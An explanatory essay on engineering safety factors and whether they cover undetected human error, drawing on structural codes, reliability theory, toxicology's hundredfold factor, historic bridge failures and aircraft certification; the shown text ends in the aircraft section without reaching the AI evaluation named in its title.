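# Safety factors as a margin for undetected human error, in engineering design and in AI evaluation

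## What a safety factor is and what counts as a design error

A safety factor is the ratio of a structure's calculated strength to the load it is designed to carry. Engineers make bridges, cranes, aircraft and pressure vessels stronger than their calculations require, and they usually state the extra strength as a safety factor. For example, if a steel hanger (a vertical rod that holds up a walkway) has a calculated breaking load of 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, and has to carry 50, its safety factor is 2. The load could double, or the steel could turn out half as strong as the designer thought, before the rod broke.

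"Safety factor" can also mean the minimum factor that a design code requires. A design code is the rulebook that engineers follow, and in many countries it has legal force. If the code requires a factor of at least 2, the hanger in the finished building will usually have a different one. Mills roll steel in fixed sizes and designers round up, so a rod that needed a strength of 100 may have a strength of 115 and a factor of 2.3. Some years of rust may reduce that factor to 1.8, but the requirement is still 2. Someone who reports that a collapsed walkway had a safety factor of 2 could mean either the required factor or the actual one.

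A safety factor also applies to only one type of failure. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Safe Design* (2006) that a part may need one factor against plastic deformation, the permanent stretching of the metal, and another against fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. The hanger could have a factor of 2 against snapping but barely above 1 against fatigue. A safety margin can also be an added amount instead of a ratio, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

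### From spare strength to a number

Builders have provided spare strength since at least antiquity, but explicit safety factors date only from the 1860s, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*. In that decade, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. The term is slightly older. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example comes from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics.

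Others recommended factors far above 2. A table in an old *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* gives 5 for steel in a building with little or no machinery and 15 for steel in a rolling mill. For the same range of uses, cast iron goes from 6 to 25 and brickwork from 15 to 40. The compiler offered these figures only as a guide.

In daily work, designers usually built the factor into an allowable stress. They divided the strength of the material by the factor once, then checked that no stress in the structure exceeded the result. For steel in tension, *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a university teaching page from Missouri S&T, gives a range of 45 to 60 per cent of the yield stress (the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently), which amounts to a factor between about 1.7 and 2.2. British codes also usually included the factor as a single number within the permissible stresses,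 according to *A history of the safety factors* (2011).

*Eurocodes reliability basics* (Calgaro, 2021) describes the older coefficients as a single allowance for all the uncertainties. But engineers know the weight of a concrete floor quite accurately and next winter's snow hardly at all, and a single factor gives both the same reserve. A single factor can also fail where two loads oppose each other. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* (Thoft-Christensen, 2007) mentions the columns on the windward side of a tall building, where gravity pushes down while the wind pulls up. Suppose gravity pushes down on such a column with a force of 100 and the wind pulls up with 90. The net force is a compression of 10, so with a factor of 2 the designer provides for a compression of 20. If the wind is one fifth stronger, it pulls up with 108, and the column is in tension, which it was not designed for.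 A larger factor on the net force would not have helped, because it would only increase the compression the designer provides for.

### Characteristic values and partial factors

The remedy was a two-step method that gives each uncertain quantity its own allowance. Work on it began in earnest in 1953 with the founding of the European Committee for Concrete, according to A. N. Beal's *Limit State at 40*, a paper listed by the Institution of Structural Engineers.

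The designer starts from characteristic values, which are deliberately cautious values of each load and strength. The term dates from the late 1950s, when code writers had accepted that few loads or strengths have a clear upper or lower limit. For a material's strength, the characteristic value is typically one that 95 to 99 per cent of samples exceed. For wind or snow, it is a load with a small, stated chance of being exceeded in a given period, such as 2 per cent in any year. A structure's own weight varies so little that designers can use the mean.

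Then come the partial factors. The designer multiplies each characteristic load by one factor and divides each characteristic strength by another, and the design passes if

factored load effect ≤ factored resistance,

where the load effect is the force or bending that the loads produce in the member. In the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, the usual factors are 1.35 on permanent loads and 1.50 on variable ones, as Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, sets out; he chairs the committee in charge of that standard.

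Suppose the walkway accounts for 30 of the hanger's 50 kilonewtons and the people on it for 20, and that these loads and the strength of 100 are characteristic values. The factored load is 1.35 × 30 + 1.50 × 20 = 70.5. With a factor of 1.15 on the steel, chosen here for illustration, the factored resistance is 100 ÷ 1.15, or about 87, so the hanger passes. Any strength above about 81 would also have passed, so the partial factors are together equivalent to a single factor of about 1.6. The equivalent factor would be about 1.7 if the whole load were people and 1.55 if it were all dead weight, because the less predictable load gets the larger margin. On the windward column, the method leaves the helpful gravity load unchanged and increases only the wind load, which gives 100 − 1.50 × 90 = −35. The negative result means uplift, so the designer anchors the column.

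American engineers write the check as γ<sub>D</sub>P<sub>D</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub>P<sub>L</sub> < φP<sub>U</sub>, with dead load and live load on the left and a factor φ that multiplies the strength instead of dividing it. According to Thoft-Christensen, committees in many countries replaced their single factors with sets of this kind between 1970 and 2000. The first Eurocodes followed between 2002 and 2007. A second generation has been appearing since 2023, and Britain will withdraw the first on 30 March 2028, according to the foreword to BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026). Committees took a good deal from older practice when they set figures like 1.35.

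### The reliability index

The chance of failure depends on more than the safety factor. *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2001), a report for NASA, derives the relationship between the two for several simple cases. In one, the strength is known exactly and the stress follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The probability of survival is then Φ((s − 1)/v), where s is the ratio of the strength to the average stress, v is the standard deviation of the stress divided by its average, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean.

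For the hanger, s = 2 in this formula. If v is 0.25, the strength is four standard deviations above the average stress, and the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000. If the load varies twice as much, so that v is 0.5, the strength is two standard deviations above the average stress, and the probability of failure is about 2 in 100. Failure is about 700 times as likely in the second case, although the safety factor is 2 in both.

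Code writers therefore state their aims as a distance in standard deviations, which they call the reliability index, β. The definition in the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, in JCSS's *Reliability*, is

β = −Φ⁻¹(P<sub>f</sub>),

where P<sub>f</sub> is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ runs the normal curve backwards, from a probability to a number of standard deviations. The two hangers have indices of 4 and 2. For a quick conversion Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, suggests P<sub>f</sub> ≈ 10<sup>−β</sup> for values between 1 and 4, which is good for a first impression and can be off by a factor of about three. The Eurocode's standard target is 3.8 over a working life of 50 years, or about 7 in 100,000. It rises to 4.3, about 9 in a million, where the consequences of failure are high, and drops to 3.3, about 5 in 10,000, where they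 are slight.

These failure probabilities are notional. Analysts calculate them from assumed distributions of load and strength, not from counts of collapses, and Thoft-Christensen warns against reading such targets as frequencies. The distributions also assume a certain standard of checking, inspection and quality control. Most of the argument about human error depends on this assumption, which is easy to overlook.

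### Variation, theory and mistakes

One possible purpose of the reserve in the hanger is to cover natural variation. Some winters bring more snow than others, and some batches of steel are weaker. Engineers can measure this variation and fit distributions to it, but Hansson notes that there are often too few test data to tell two similar distributions apart, and that such distributions can agree closely in the middle and differ greatly at the extremes, where failures happen.

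The reserve might also make up for faults in the theory. Formulas for the strength of a beam or a joint are approximations, and a structure seldom responds exactly as predicted even when its engineers know every load and dimension. Thoft-Christensen includes this error in the reliability calculation by adding a random variable, the ratio of actual to predicted strength. Hansson groups imperfect theory with unknown failure mechanisms and human error as uncertainties that probabilities capture badly, since it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Each is right about some cases. Engineers can measure the error of a formula that has been checked against hundreds of laboratory tests, but they could not measure the error from ignoring fatigue or brittle fracture before they knew of them.

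The word "error" needs a narrower meaning when applied to human mistakes, because people never build exactly what the drawing shows. A slab that comes out a few millimetres thin is part of the ordinary variation among slabs, and code writers can allow for it like other variation. A gross error is different. Thoft-Christensen defines it as "a major or fundamental mistake" in planning, design, analysis, construction, use or maintenance that could cause failure. He stresses that it is a discrete event, not an extreme value in the tail of a distribution, because once it has happened, the old distributions no longer describe the structure.

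Gross errors can be ordinary mistakes. A designer allows for office furniture, but the tenant fills the room with heavy equipment, so the design load is too low. Someone types the hanger's load as 5 instead of 50, and the calculation gives a wrong result even though every later step is correct. On site, a crew runs short of the specified rod and hangs the walkway from a thinner one, or misreads the drawing and casts a slab 100 millimetres thick instead of 150. Some gross errors don't reduce safety, since a mistake can also make a structure stronger than necessary.

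Thoft-Christensen works one case through. A member made of steel with an average yield strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre (standard deviation 25) carries a stress that averages 230 (standard deviation 43). The index is the gap between the averages divided by their combined scatter:

β = (380 − 230) / √(25² + 43²) = 3.02,

a failure probability of about 1.3 in 1,000. Now someone uses a lower grade of steel, with an average of 280 and the same scatter. The index falls to 1.00 and the probability of failure rises to 0.16, about one in six. The loads are what they were. Thoft-Christensen asks readers not to make much of the particular numbers, which rest on arbitrary assumptions, but the mechanism is general.

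These categories overlap somewhat. Thoft-Christensen counts a failure mode that the whole profession has yet to discover as a gross error, even though no individual made a mistake, but it could equally be classed as faulty theory. He distinguishes this from an engineer overlooking a failure mode that colleagues know about, which training and checking can prevent. Vrouwenvelder's table of foreseeable hazards has one column for normal loads, including extreme values, and another for human errors, which covers design, material and construction errors, misuse, lack of maintenance and miscommunication. He adds that methods exist for estimating how often people make such errors, but that they are still far from any useful connection with structural reliability analysis.

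### Intended cover and actual cover

Debates about safety factors and human error often confuse what engineers meant the margin to cover with what it actually covers. Codes, textbooks and papers by the people who wrote them give conflicting evidence of what engineers meant. Hansson, citing standard accounts of structural mechanics, includes human error among the things safety factors are supposed to compensate for. The textbook passages that Elishakoff collected mention overloading, uneven materials, inaccurate construction and imperfect theory, but none mentions a blunder by the designer. The committee behind the current Eurocode attached a note disclaiming any allowance for gross human errors, and Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the danger from such errors.

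None of this settles the second question, because a rod's strength doesn't depend on why the designer chose it. If a contractor mistakenly loads the hanger with 80 kilonewtons, it will hold, provided the steel is as good as the calculation assumed. The steel mix-up shows how the two questions get confused. Five out of six members made of the wrong steel would survive, so one engineer can fairly claim that the margin absorbed the mistake. Another can point out, from the same calculation, that the mistake made failure more than a hundred times as likely. Both could be talking about a margin sized only for weak batches and heavy loads, in which case the wrong steel removed strength that was meant to cover those.

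## The case that safety factors are partly there to absorb mistakes

Hansson argues that engineers need safety factors for dangers they cannot put into a probability calculation, and that their own mistakes are among those dangers. On the standard accounts that he cites, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw,
2. materials worse than the designer foresaw,
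3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails,
4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about yet,
5. human error, for instance in design.

Hansson credits the list to two engineers, citing Franz Knoll's 1976 commentary on the philosophy of safety margins in a Canadian civil engineering journal and F. Moses's 1997 paper on reliability-based optimisation. In his encyclopedia entry, *Safety Factors*, Hansson words the item on human error more narrowly, as error "in design or calculations", which excludes construction errors such as hanging a walkway from the wrong rod.

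### Variability and uncertainty

Hansson classes high loads and weak materials as variability, and the other three sources as uncertainty. The term "uncertainty" comes from decision theory, where "risk" means that people know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and "uncertainty" means that they don't, as when they choose between two dinner parties. Sometimes they don't even know the possible outcomes.

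Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error belong together because all three are faults in what engineers know or how they apply it. A misplaced decimal point is a fault in the calculation itself, unlike a heavy snowfall, which the calculation describes.

The border between the two groups is not fixed, though, since engineers can measure the error of a well-tested formula. A design office that logged every slip its checkers found would eventually have an error rate to use in its calculations, but that rate would leave out the slips nobody found. Hansson's point seems right for those slips and for mechanisms not yet discovered.

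The owners of the Titanic trusted its sixteen watertight compartments and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder today with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis gives an extremely low probability of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis could be wrong.

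Some arithmetic shows how much this possibility matters. Let the calculated chance of sinking be one in a billion, let e be the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and let q be the chance that the ship sinks if it does. The overall chance is then roughly

P ≈ 10<sup>−9</sup> + e × q.

If e is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, both figures invented for the example, P is about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and refining the analysis will not lower it unless e also falls. A critic could object that this is itself a probability calculation, so probability can account for mistakes after all, but nobody has good values for e and q. A more serious problem is that the possibility of a wrong calculation would justify any precaution. To decide where to stop, the engineer needs at least a rough idea of e and q, which Hansson's argument does not supply.

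Engineers increasingly use probabilistic risk assessment to decide how large their safety measures should be. This method calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of its causes. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that it and safety factors are complementary. They find probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications too uncertain to give an objective probability of failure. They call safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

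This division of labour makes sense because a ranking can still be right when an error has made the absolute figures wrong. If an analyst estimates that the walkway's rods are ten times as likely to fail as its floor beams, but has underestimated the crowd, both failure probabilities are wrong, but the rods probably still deserve attention first. The owner needs the absolute figure to know whether the walkway is safe, so a reserve is worth having in case that figure is wrong.

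### The factor of 100 in toxicology

Toxicologists also build in a reserve against their own ignorance. In 1954 Arnold J. Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking a dose that does no harm to laboratory animals, per kilogram of body weight, and dividing it by 100. If 50 milligrams per kilogram does no harm to rats, the acceptable daily intake is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. Toxicologists still widely use the factor of 100, and according to *Safety Factors* they now often explain it as 10 for the difference between animals and people times 10 for the differences among people. For substances they believe are severely toxic to humans, they may divide by 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000.

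*Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines safety factors in terms of burdens on a system instead of loads, so that one definition fits both engineering and toxicology. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found no signs that the two fields had ever communicated about safety factors. According to that paper, both have to separate natural variability from lack of knowledge, and in both the extremes of a distribution matter most. Both also face countervailing risks, where a precaution against one danger adds to another, as when a thicker slab is stronger but also heavier.

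The modern version of the toxicologists' rule has more parts. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give it as

reference dose = NOAEL ÷ (U<sub>A</sub> × U<sub>H</sub> × U<sub>S</sub> × U<sub>D</sub> × M).

The reference dose is a dose unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. The NOAEL, or "no observed adverse effect level", is the dose that caused no observed harm in the animal study.

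| Divisor | What it allows for | Usual size |
|---|---|---|
| U<sub>A</sub> | people may be more sensitive than the animals | 10 |
| U<sub>H</sub> | some people are more sensitive than others | 10, at times as low as 1 |
| U<sub>S</sub> | a short study stands in for long exposure | less than 10 |
| U<sub>D</sub> | the studies don't cover enough of the possible harms | 1 to 100 |
| M | further considerations, on expert judgement | less than 10 |

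The divisor U<sub>D</sub> is explicitly a reserve against ignorance, and it grows as the evidence gets thinner. This makes it a very clear precedent for Hansson's argument. However, none of the divisors is meant to cover mistakes, unless an expert uses M for that purpose. The parallel therefore supports the claim that safety factors cover gaps in knowledge, but it extends to human error only indirectly.

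Safety factors can plausibly cover mistakes too. If a laboratory reports a harmless dose of 50 milligrams when the true figure is 10, a hundredfold safety factor sets the limit at 0.5 milligrams, which is still a twentieth of the true figure.

### Rules for decisions that cannot wait

Why use a rule as crude as "divide by 100"? Classical decision theory has a more exact recipe. List the possible outcomes of an action, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add the products:

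EV = Σ Pr(o<sub>i</sub>) × V(o<sub>i</sub>).

In expected utility theory, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility. Clausen and Cantwell distinguish two ways of reading this. As a criterion of rightness, it defines which action is best. As a decision method, it requires people to calculate, which they often cannot do. They may not know the probabilities. For example, nobody can test a chemical on humans to find out how poisonous it is. They may also lack the time, or an agreed way to weigh deaths against building costs.

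On this account, safety factor rules are decision methods for people with incomplete data. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. A two-second rule would leave too little margin for variation in people's reaction times, and a four-second rule would add safety that drivers don't need. The three-second rule already roughly balances speed against collisions, so drivers don't have to work out that balance themselves and can watch the road.

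A scientist who lacks data can decline to give an answer, but a designer still has to decide how thick a rod will be. Clausen and Cantwell say that anyone who relies on a safety factor in such a case takes an epistemic risk, meaning that the size of the danger is itself uncertain. They therefore regard any verdict of "sufficiently safe" as provisional.

Clausen and Cantwell also suggest how a safety factor could have come to include an allowance for mistakes without anybody intending it. Some factors are old, and people have changed them step by step, presumably in response to accidents and new research, until the original reasons were partly lost. If a committee raises a factor after a collapse caused by a blunder, the new factor contains some allowance for blunders of that kind, whatever the committee says it is for. This is a good argument against inferring a factor's function from its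 official justification, but it depends on the history being right, and they offer their account as a possibility.

Their paper also shows how a default safety factor can fail to cover ignorance. In an invented example, a study finds that 4 milligrams per kilogram does not blind rats, and the statistical range for the highest harmless dose runs from 2 to 7.3. Other data indicate that humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. Together these put the highest harmless dose for humans between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams per kilogram. Under the usual factor of 10, every dose below 0.4 counts as safe, but part of the range lies below 0.4, so the data don't support that conclusion. With fewer data the range would be wider and the reserve should be larger, but the factor would still be 10.

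### Engineers who rely on the reserve

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University, makes a similar case from the history of failures. He also calls the factor of safety a "factor of ignorance". Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human*, a reader's notes on Petroski's book of that name, summarises his view that the factor lets several things go wrong without bringing the structure down. He expects faults because people make the structures, and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *No Success Like Failure* quotes him as writing that the products of human endeavour are "naturally, necessarily, and sometimes notoriously flawed".

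The favourite example is the Brooklyn Bridge, which John Roebling designed with a safety factor of six. After his death, his son Washington took over and discovered that a dishonest supplier had put substandard wire into the cables. According to Simanaitis Says (2013), an engineering blog, analysis showed that the bad wire had reduced the factor only to five. The London Review of Books' *To Forgive Design* adds that Washington therefore left the wire in place.

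A fall from six to five is a loss of one sixth of the strength. The same loss would have left a bridge with a factor of 1.1 at about 0.9, below the load it had to carry. The large margin therefore absorbed a fraud that the load tables did not account for. But the case is less clear-cut than the retellings suggest, because Novel Investor reports that Washington Roebling, who knew about the fault by then, also added wire to make up for the bad wire. The margin let him leave the cables in place, which is a large benefit but a different one from protection against a fault that nobody ever finds.

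David Blockley, a structural engineer at the University of Bristol, offers less straightforward support for this view. In *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* (Blockley, 1980), he writes that traditional safety factors are crude and "ignore the possibility of human error". He also writes that conservative theories and overall safety factors together are enough to "cater for all the unknown eventualities of the real world". The two statements are compatible if the first is about what engineers consider when setting the factors and the second is about what the factors do in practice.

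Blockley also explains why structural engineers depend on reserves more than car makers do. A car maker can break prototypes and correct the faults before production starts. A bridge is usually the only one of its kind, and testing it to destruction is impractical. Many of the mistakes that a prototype would have exposed therefore stay in the finished bridge.

### The argument from unknown location

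Together, these writers supply the materials for a short argument:

1. Some errors survive every check.
2. Nobody knows where in the structure they are.
3. A reserve applied everywhere is the only protection that works without that knowledge.
4. So engineers should keep such a reserve, and part of its purpose is to absorb mistakes.

The evidence for the premise about checks is strong. In the most ordinary kind of failure, someone sees a fault and says nothing. After the King Street Bridge in Melbourne failed in 1962, investigators found paint inside some of the fatigue cracks, so a workman may well have painted over them. Before the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in 1879, its inspector had found loose ties and broken bolts. He didn't report them to the designer, and he paid for some of the repair materials himself.

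Checks can also fail because the checker shares the designer's misconception. Robert Stephenson sized the 98-foot cast-iron girders of his Dee Bridge, which collapsed in 1847, with a formula derived from tests on beams of at most 10 feet. The girders probably failed by buckling sideways, which engineers of the time did not understand, so any competent colleague would have approved the calculation. Petroski (2004), in *Past and Future Failures*, quotes James Sutherland's description of the girder episode as "group myopia" among the most distinguished engineers of the day, and blames such collective short-sightedness for most colossal failures.

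Still, checking catches many errors. Blockley describes the German system, in which only engineers with ten years of successful independent work may check designs, and says that people credit it with preventing many failures. Some errors go undetected, but better checking reduces their number.

Engineers almost by definition don't know where the surviving errors are, since they would correct any they knew about, but they do know something about where errors are likely. Blockley drew up 25 statements for assessing a project, including that the form of structure is well tried, that no basic dimension departs sharply from earlier practice, and that the contractor has experience of this type of work. The Dee Bridge would have scored badly on the statement about dimensions, because it had the longest span of about 60 similar bridges. This knowledge is incomplete, partly because firms have commercial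 reasons not to disclose their near misses. But it is enough to justify a larger margin and more checking for novel structures than for familiar ones, much as toxicologists raise U<sub>D</sub> when there is little study data.

The weakest premise is that only a general reserve will work, partly because a safety factor covers only the types of failure that somebody thought to calculate. Thomas Telford gave the chains of his Menai suspension bridge in Wales five times the iron that theory required. But gales badly damaged the bridge in 1826, the year it opened, and the engineers had to add bracing between the chains to limit the vibration.

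The mistake can also remove the reserve. Two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. Each of the critical connections could carry about 18,600 pounds, which, according to Novel Investor, was roughly the weight of the structure hanging from it. That left no capacity for the people on the walkways. A general policy of generous safety factors would have helped only if someone had applied it to those connections.

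A defender can reply that extra material often protects against things nobody calculated. The formula used for the Dee Bridge was just as wrong about buckling in shorter bridges of the same kind, and the reserve strength in their girders presumably helped to hide the error. But every bridge that stood also gave engineers another reason to trust the formula.

Other protections besides a reserve also work without anyone knowing where the error is. Telford's men pulled every bar of the Menai chains to twice its working stress and struck it with a hammer while it was under tension, which would expose a weak bar wherever it was. This test does depend on a margin, because a sound bar has to survive it. Independent barriers work in the same way. The Swedish nuclear waste plan that Hansson describes puts the waste in a copper canister, the canister in clay and the clay in deep rock, so that if the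 canister fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay may still hold the waste. The equivalent in a structure is a second path for the load, so that losing one rod doesn't bring down the floor. Vrouwenvelder notes that present practice still includes this kind of robustness design alongside reliability analysis.

A narrower version of the premise survives these objections. Spare strength protects people even if nobody notices the fault, provided the fault is small enough and affects a type of failure for which there is some reserve. A check or test protects them only if it reveals the fault and someone then acts on it. Alternative load paths and independent barriers can also protect against unnoticed faults, so the argument supports them too.

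The remaining difficulty is that a reserve in every member costs money, though the great majority of members contain no mistake. *Safety Factors* compares structures with trees, which survive storms better with thick trunks but may lose the competition for light to taller, thinner neighbours. Thorburn and MacArthur, who see gross error as the greatest risk to public safety, think that adjusting partial factors mainly affects serviceability and economy. Blockley suggests simple, conservative codes for straightforward buildings and independent checkers, on the German model, for complex ones.

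## The case that safety factors do not cover human error

Engineers have written the opposite view into structural codes. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Annex D* states that the numbers in the committee's model code "do not include the effect of gross errors". It calls this one of the main reasons why calculated failure probabilities differ from observed failure rates.

The remark ends a discussion of what the calculated probabilities mean. The committee treats a probability as the best available statement of what a group of experts believes. Such beliefs should be right on average over many decisions, as long as the experts are neither systematically too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Like Thoft-Christensen, the committee rejects reading the probabilities as frequencies of collapse, because the data are too few and the world changes too much. It also rejects treating them as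 meaningless in themselves and judging a code sound if it produces, on average, the same designs as its successful predecessor, because engineers could then not update the probabilities with new measurements.

Leaving out gross errors seems to break that condition, since anyone who ignores mistakes will be too optimistic about real buildings. But the probabilities still make sense as conditional ones. On this reading, the Eurocode's target of about 7 in 100,000 is the chance of failure for a structure in which nobody has made a gross error. How well it describes real buildings then depends on what code writers do to keep gross errors out of them.

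### What the Eurocode committee assumes

The committee responsible for EN 1990, the standard on which the other Eurocodes rest, lists its conditions near the start. In the text as amended in 2026, which BSI publishes for Britain, the committee assumes that

- qualified and experienced people design the structure with reasonable skill and care,
- people with appropriate skill and experience build it,
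- someone adequately controls and supervises the work, in factories and on site,
- builders use materials and products as the standards and the project specifications require,
- someone adequately inspects and maintains the structure,
- its owners use it as the designers assumed.

The word "inspects" is a late addition. *FprEN 1990*, the final draft of the 2023 edition as listed by UNI, the Italian standards body, assumes only adequate maintenance.

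Many gross errors break one of these assumptions. A tenant who fills an office with heavy equipment breaks the last one, and a crew that hangs a walkway from a thinner rod breaks the one about materials. The assumptions about design concern the designer rather than the design, so a qualified, careful engineer can meet them and still type 5 instead of 50. Only the assumption about control and supervision offers any protection against that slip, and it does not specify how thorough the control must be.

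In the Eurocodes, "shall" marks a strict requirement and "should" a strong recommendation, from which designers may depart if they can justify it technically. Formichi quotes two clauses on reliability. Under the first, designers shall achieve the required reliability by following the Eurocodes, and under the second, they should take appropriate measures to avoid gross human errors and limit their effects. The disclaimer about gross errors is a note to the second clause. The Eurocodes therefore require the calculation but only recommend protection against the errors it leaves out.

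Another note refers designers to Annex B, which covers the quality of design work, the checking of designs, the quality of construction and inspection during construction. The annex is informative, meaning that it contains guidance and not rules, and each country decides whether and how to apply it. Whether a second engineer must check the hanger calculation therefore depends on the country's own rules. The committee probably did not make the guidance compulsory, even though its factors leave out gross errors, because a European standards committee has no power to decide who may check buildings in each country. The annex states that its use depends on national law.

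### Why errors are hard to put into a factor

Ellingwood's *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) attributes most structural failures, and most of the cost of the damage, to errors in planning, design, construction and use. He credits the American version of partial factors, then new, with treating random variation and imperfect models more rationally than earlier methods did. But it still left out errors, and he argues that any meaningful attempt to reduce failure rates has to deal with them. The paper reviews mathematical tools for doing this and explains why errors are difficult to treat in a design code.

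A committee can choose a safety factor for snow because it has records of past snowfall, and future snowfall will probably be similar. It has no comparable record of mistakes. Some offices make mistakes more often than others, and nothing limits how large a mistake can be. A crew can cast a slab slightly too thin or leave out the reinforcement altogether. A factor also applies to every structure, although only a few contain a gross error.

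The hanger with a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 shows what this does to the arithmetic. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a mistake halves the strength of one such hanger in 1,000. A faulty one has only just enough strength for the average load and fails half the time. The overall probability of failure is

P ≈ 0.00003 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.00053,

and the mistakes account for more than nine tenths of it. Now make every hanger 10 per cent stronger. The probability for a sound hanger falls about fortyfold, to less than one in a million. A faulty hanger still fails about one time in three, so the overall probability falls only to about 0.00035. A check that caught half the mistakes would reduce it to about 0.00028 without any extra steel.

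The result depends on how serious the mistakes are. If they reduce a hanger's strength by only a fifth, the extra 10 per cent would make a faulty hanger about seven times less likely to fail. So the arithmetic supports the code writers' position much more strongly for large errors than for small ones.

Brehm and Hertle (2021) write in *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* that human error is "due to its very nature, not covered by safety factors". They criticize the time the profession spends arguing about the factors' values, which can shift market shares between materials and construction methods and can make it impossible to show that an existing building meets the code. Brehm and Hertle think the factors' importance is open to question, because human error causes the large majority of failures.

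Both list an affiliation with the BVPI, the German association of independent checking engineers, so they have a professional interest in design review, though that doesn't make them wrong. But "by its very nature" is too strong. A mistake does by nature fall outside the distributions from which a committee derives its factors, but whether the structure still stands depends on the size of the mistake. The member made of the wrong steel, for example, survived five times out of six.

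In 1993, as the new European codes were leading engineers to depend more on partial factors, Thorburn and MacArthur complained that too much emphasis on these factors hides the danger from gross errors. The complaint is plausible, because a designer who multiplies the wrong load by 1.35 and divides the steel's strength by 1.15 produces a calculation that looks just as careful as a correct one. They presented this as an opinion, but NASA engineers have since described a very similar case.

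### Control and robustness

In *Safety of Structures, and a New Approach to Robustness* (1999), Beeby proposes that a safe structure has to meet three independent requirements: adequate safety factors, control of design and construction, and robustness. He suggests that most failures come from errors, that the danger to people comes largely from insufficient robustness, and that changing the safety factors may not change the risk much.

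If the requirements are independent, a surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Suppose the walkway has enough hangers to stay up when any one of them breaks. If a crew on site installs one rod that is too thin, the walkway stays up because of its robustness. If the designer used too low a load for all the hangers, the remaining ones are as weak as the one that broke, and the walkway falls. A check of the calculation would have caught the designer's mistake but probably not the crew's. The safety factor might have covered a small mistake of either kind.

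Beeby also observes that engineers could treat only the safety factors quantitatively, which may help explain why committees spend so much effort on them. A committee can change a factor from 1.35 to 1.30 and calculate the effect on β, but nobody has a comparable number for the quality of supervision on a building site. Beeby offers a more rigorous method for robustness.

The Eurocodes contain a robustness rule that once explicitly mentioned human error. In the version given in the European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes*, events such as an explosion, an impact or the consequences of human errors must not damage a structure "to an extent disproportionate to the original cause". The rule permits damage, even local collapse, if it is proportionate to the cause. Under this rule, a badly made hanger may bring down one section of the walkway but not the building. Formichi's example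 of disproportionate damage is Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat brought down a whole corner of the building in 1968 and killed four people.

In the second generation, the committee redefined a robust structure as one that can withstand "unforeseen adverse events" without disproportionate damage. The definition no longer mentions human error, though an unnoticed mistake is presumably still an unforeseen adverse event. More surprisingly, the committee assumes in a note that most structures will be robust enough if their designers simply follow the Eurocodes. Designers should take additional measures when the authorities specify them or the parties to a project agree on them.

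This seems inconsistent with the disclaimer about gross errors. The committee makes no allowance for such errors but assumes that most structures designed in the ordinary way can cope with unforeseen events. If that is right, the ordinary design rules must provide some protection against mistakes, and the safety factors may well contribute to it.

Like safety factors, robustness raises the worry that engineers will treat it as permission to make mistakes. Desai (1999), in *Discussion on Safety of Structures, and a New Approach to Robustness*, welcomed Beeby's paper but feared that engineers might misinterpret its statement that robustness can limit the consequences of mistakes. Desai, who worked for the British government department responsible for the environment and transport, stressed that Beeby had presented avoiding mistakes as a separate requirement.

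### Aircraft as a test case

If safety depends mainly on finding errors, a structure with a small safety factor and very thorough checks should be safe. Airliners come close to this. Under the American Code of Federal Regulations, engineers multiply the limit load, the highest load they expect in service, by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The Code's *§ 25.305 Strength and deformation* (2010) requires a wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes to carry that load without harmful permanent deformation, and to carry 150 tonnes for at least three seconds without failing.

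Engineers often say that a safety factor of 1.5 is enough because manufacturers test each design to its ultimate load and airlines inspect the aircraft in service. The regulations mostly support this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.307 Proof of structure*, a manufacturer may rely on analysis instead of tests only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, it must run tests that verify the structure's behaviour up to the required loads.

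FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, divides structures into three groups:

| Structure | Usual evidence |
|---|---|
| New | analysis plus new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar to a tested design | analysis, earlier tests and some additional testing |
| Nearly identical to a tested design | analysis and earlier tests |

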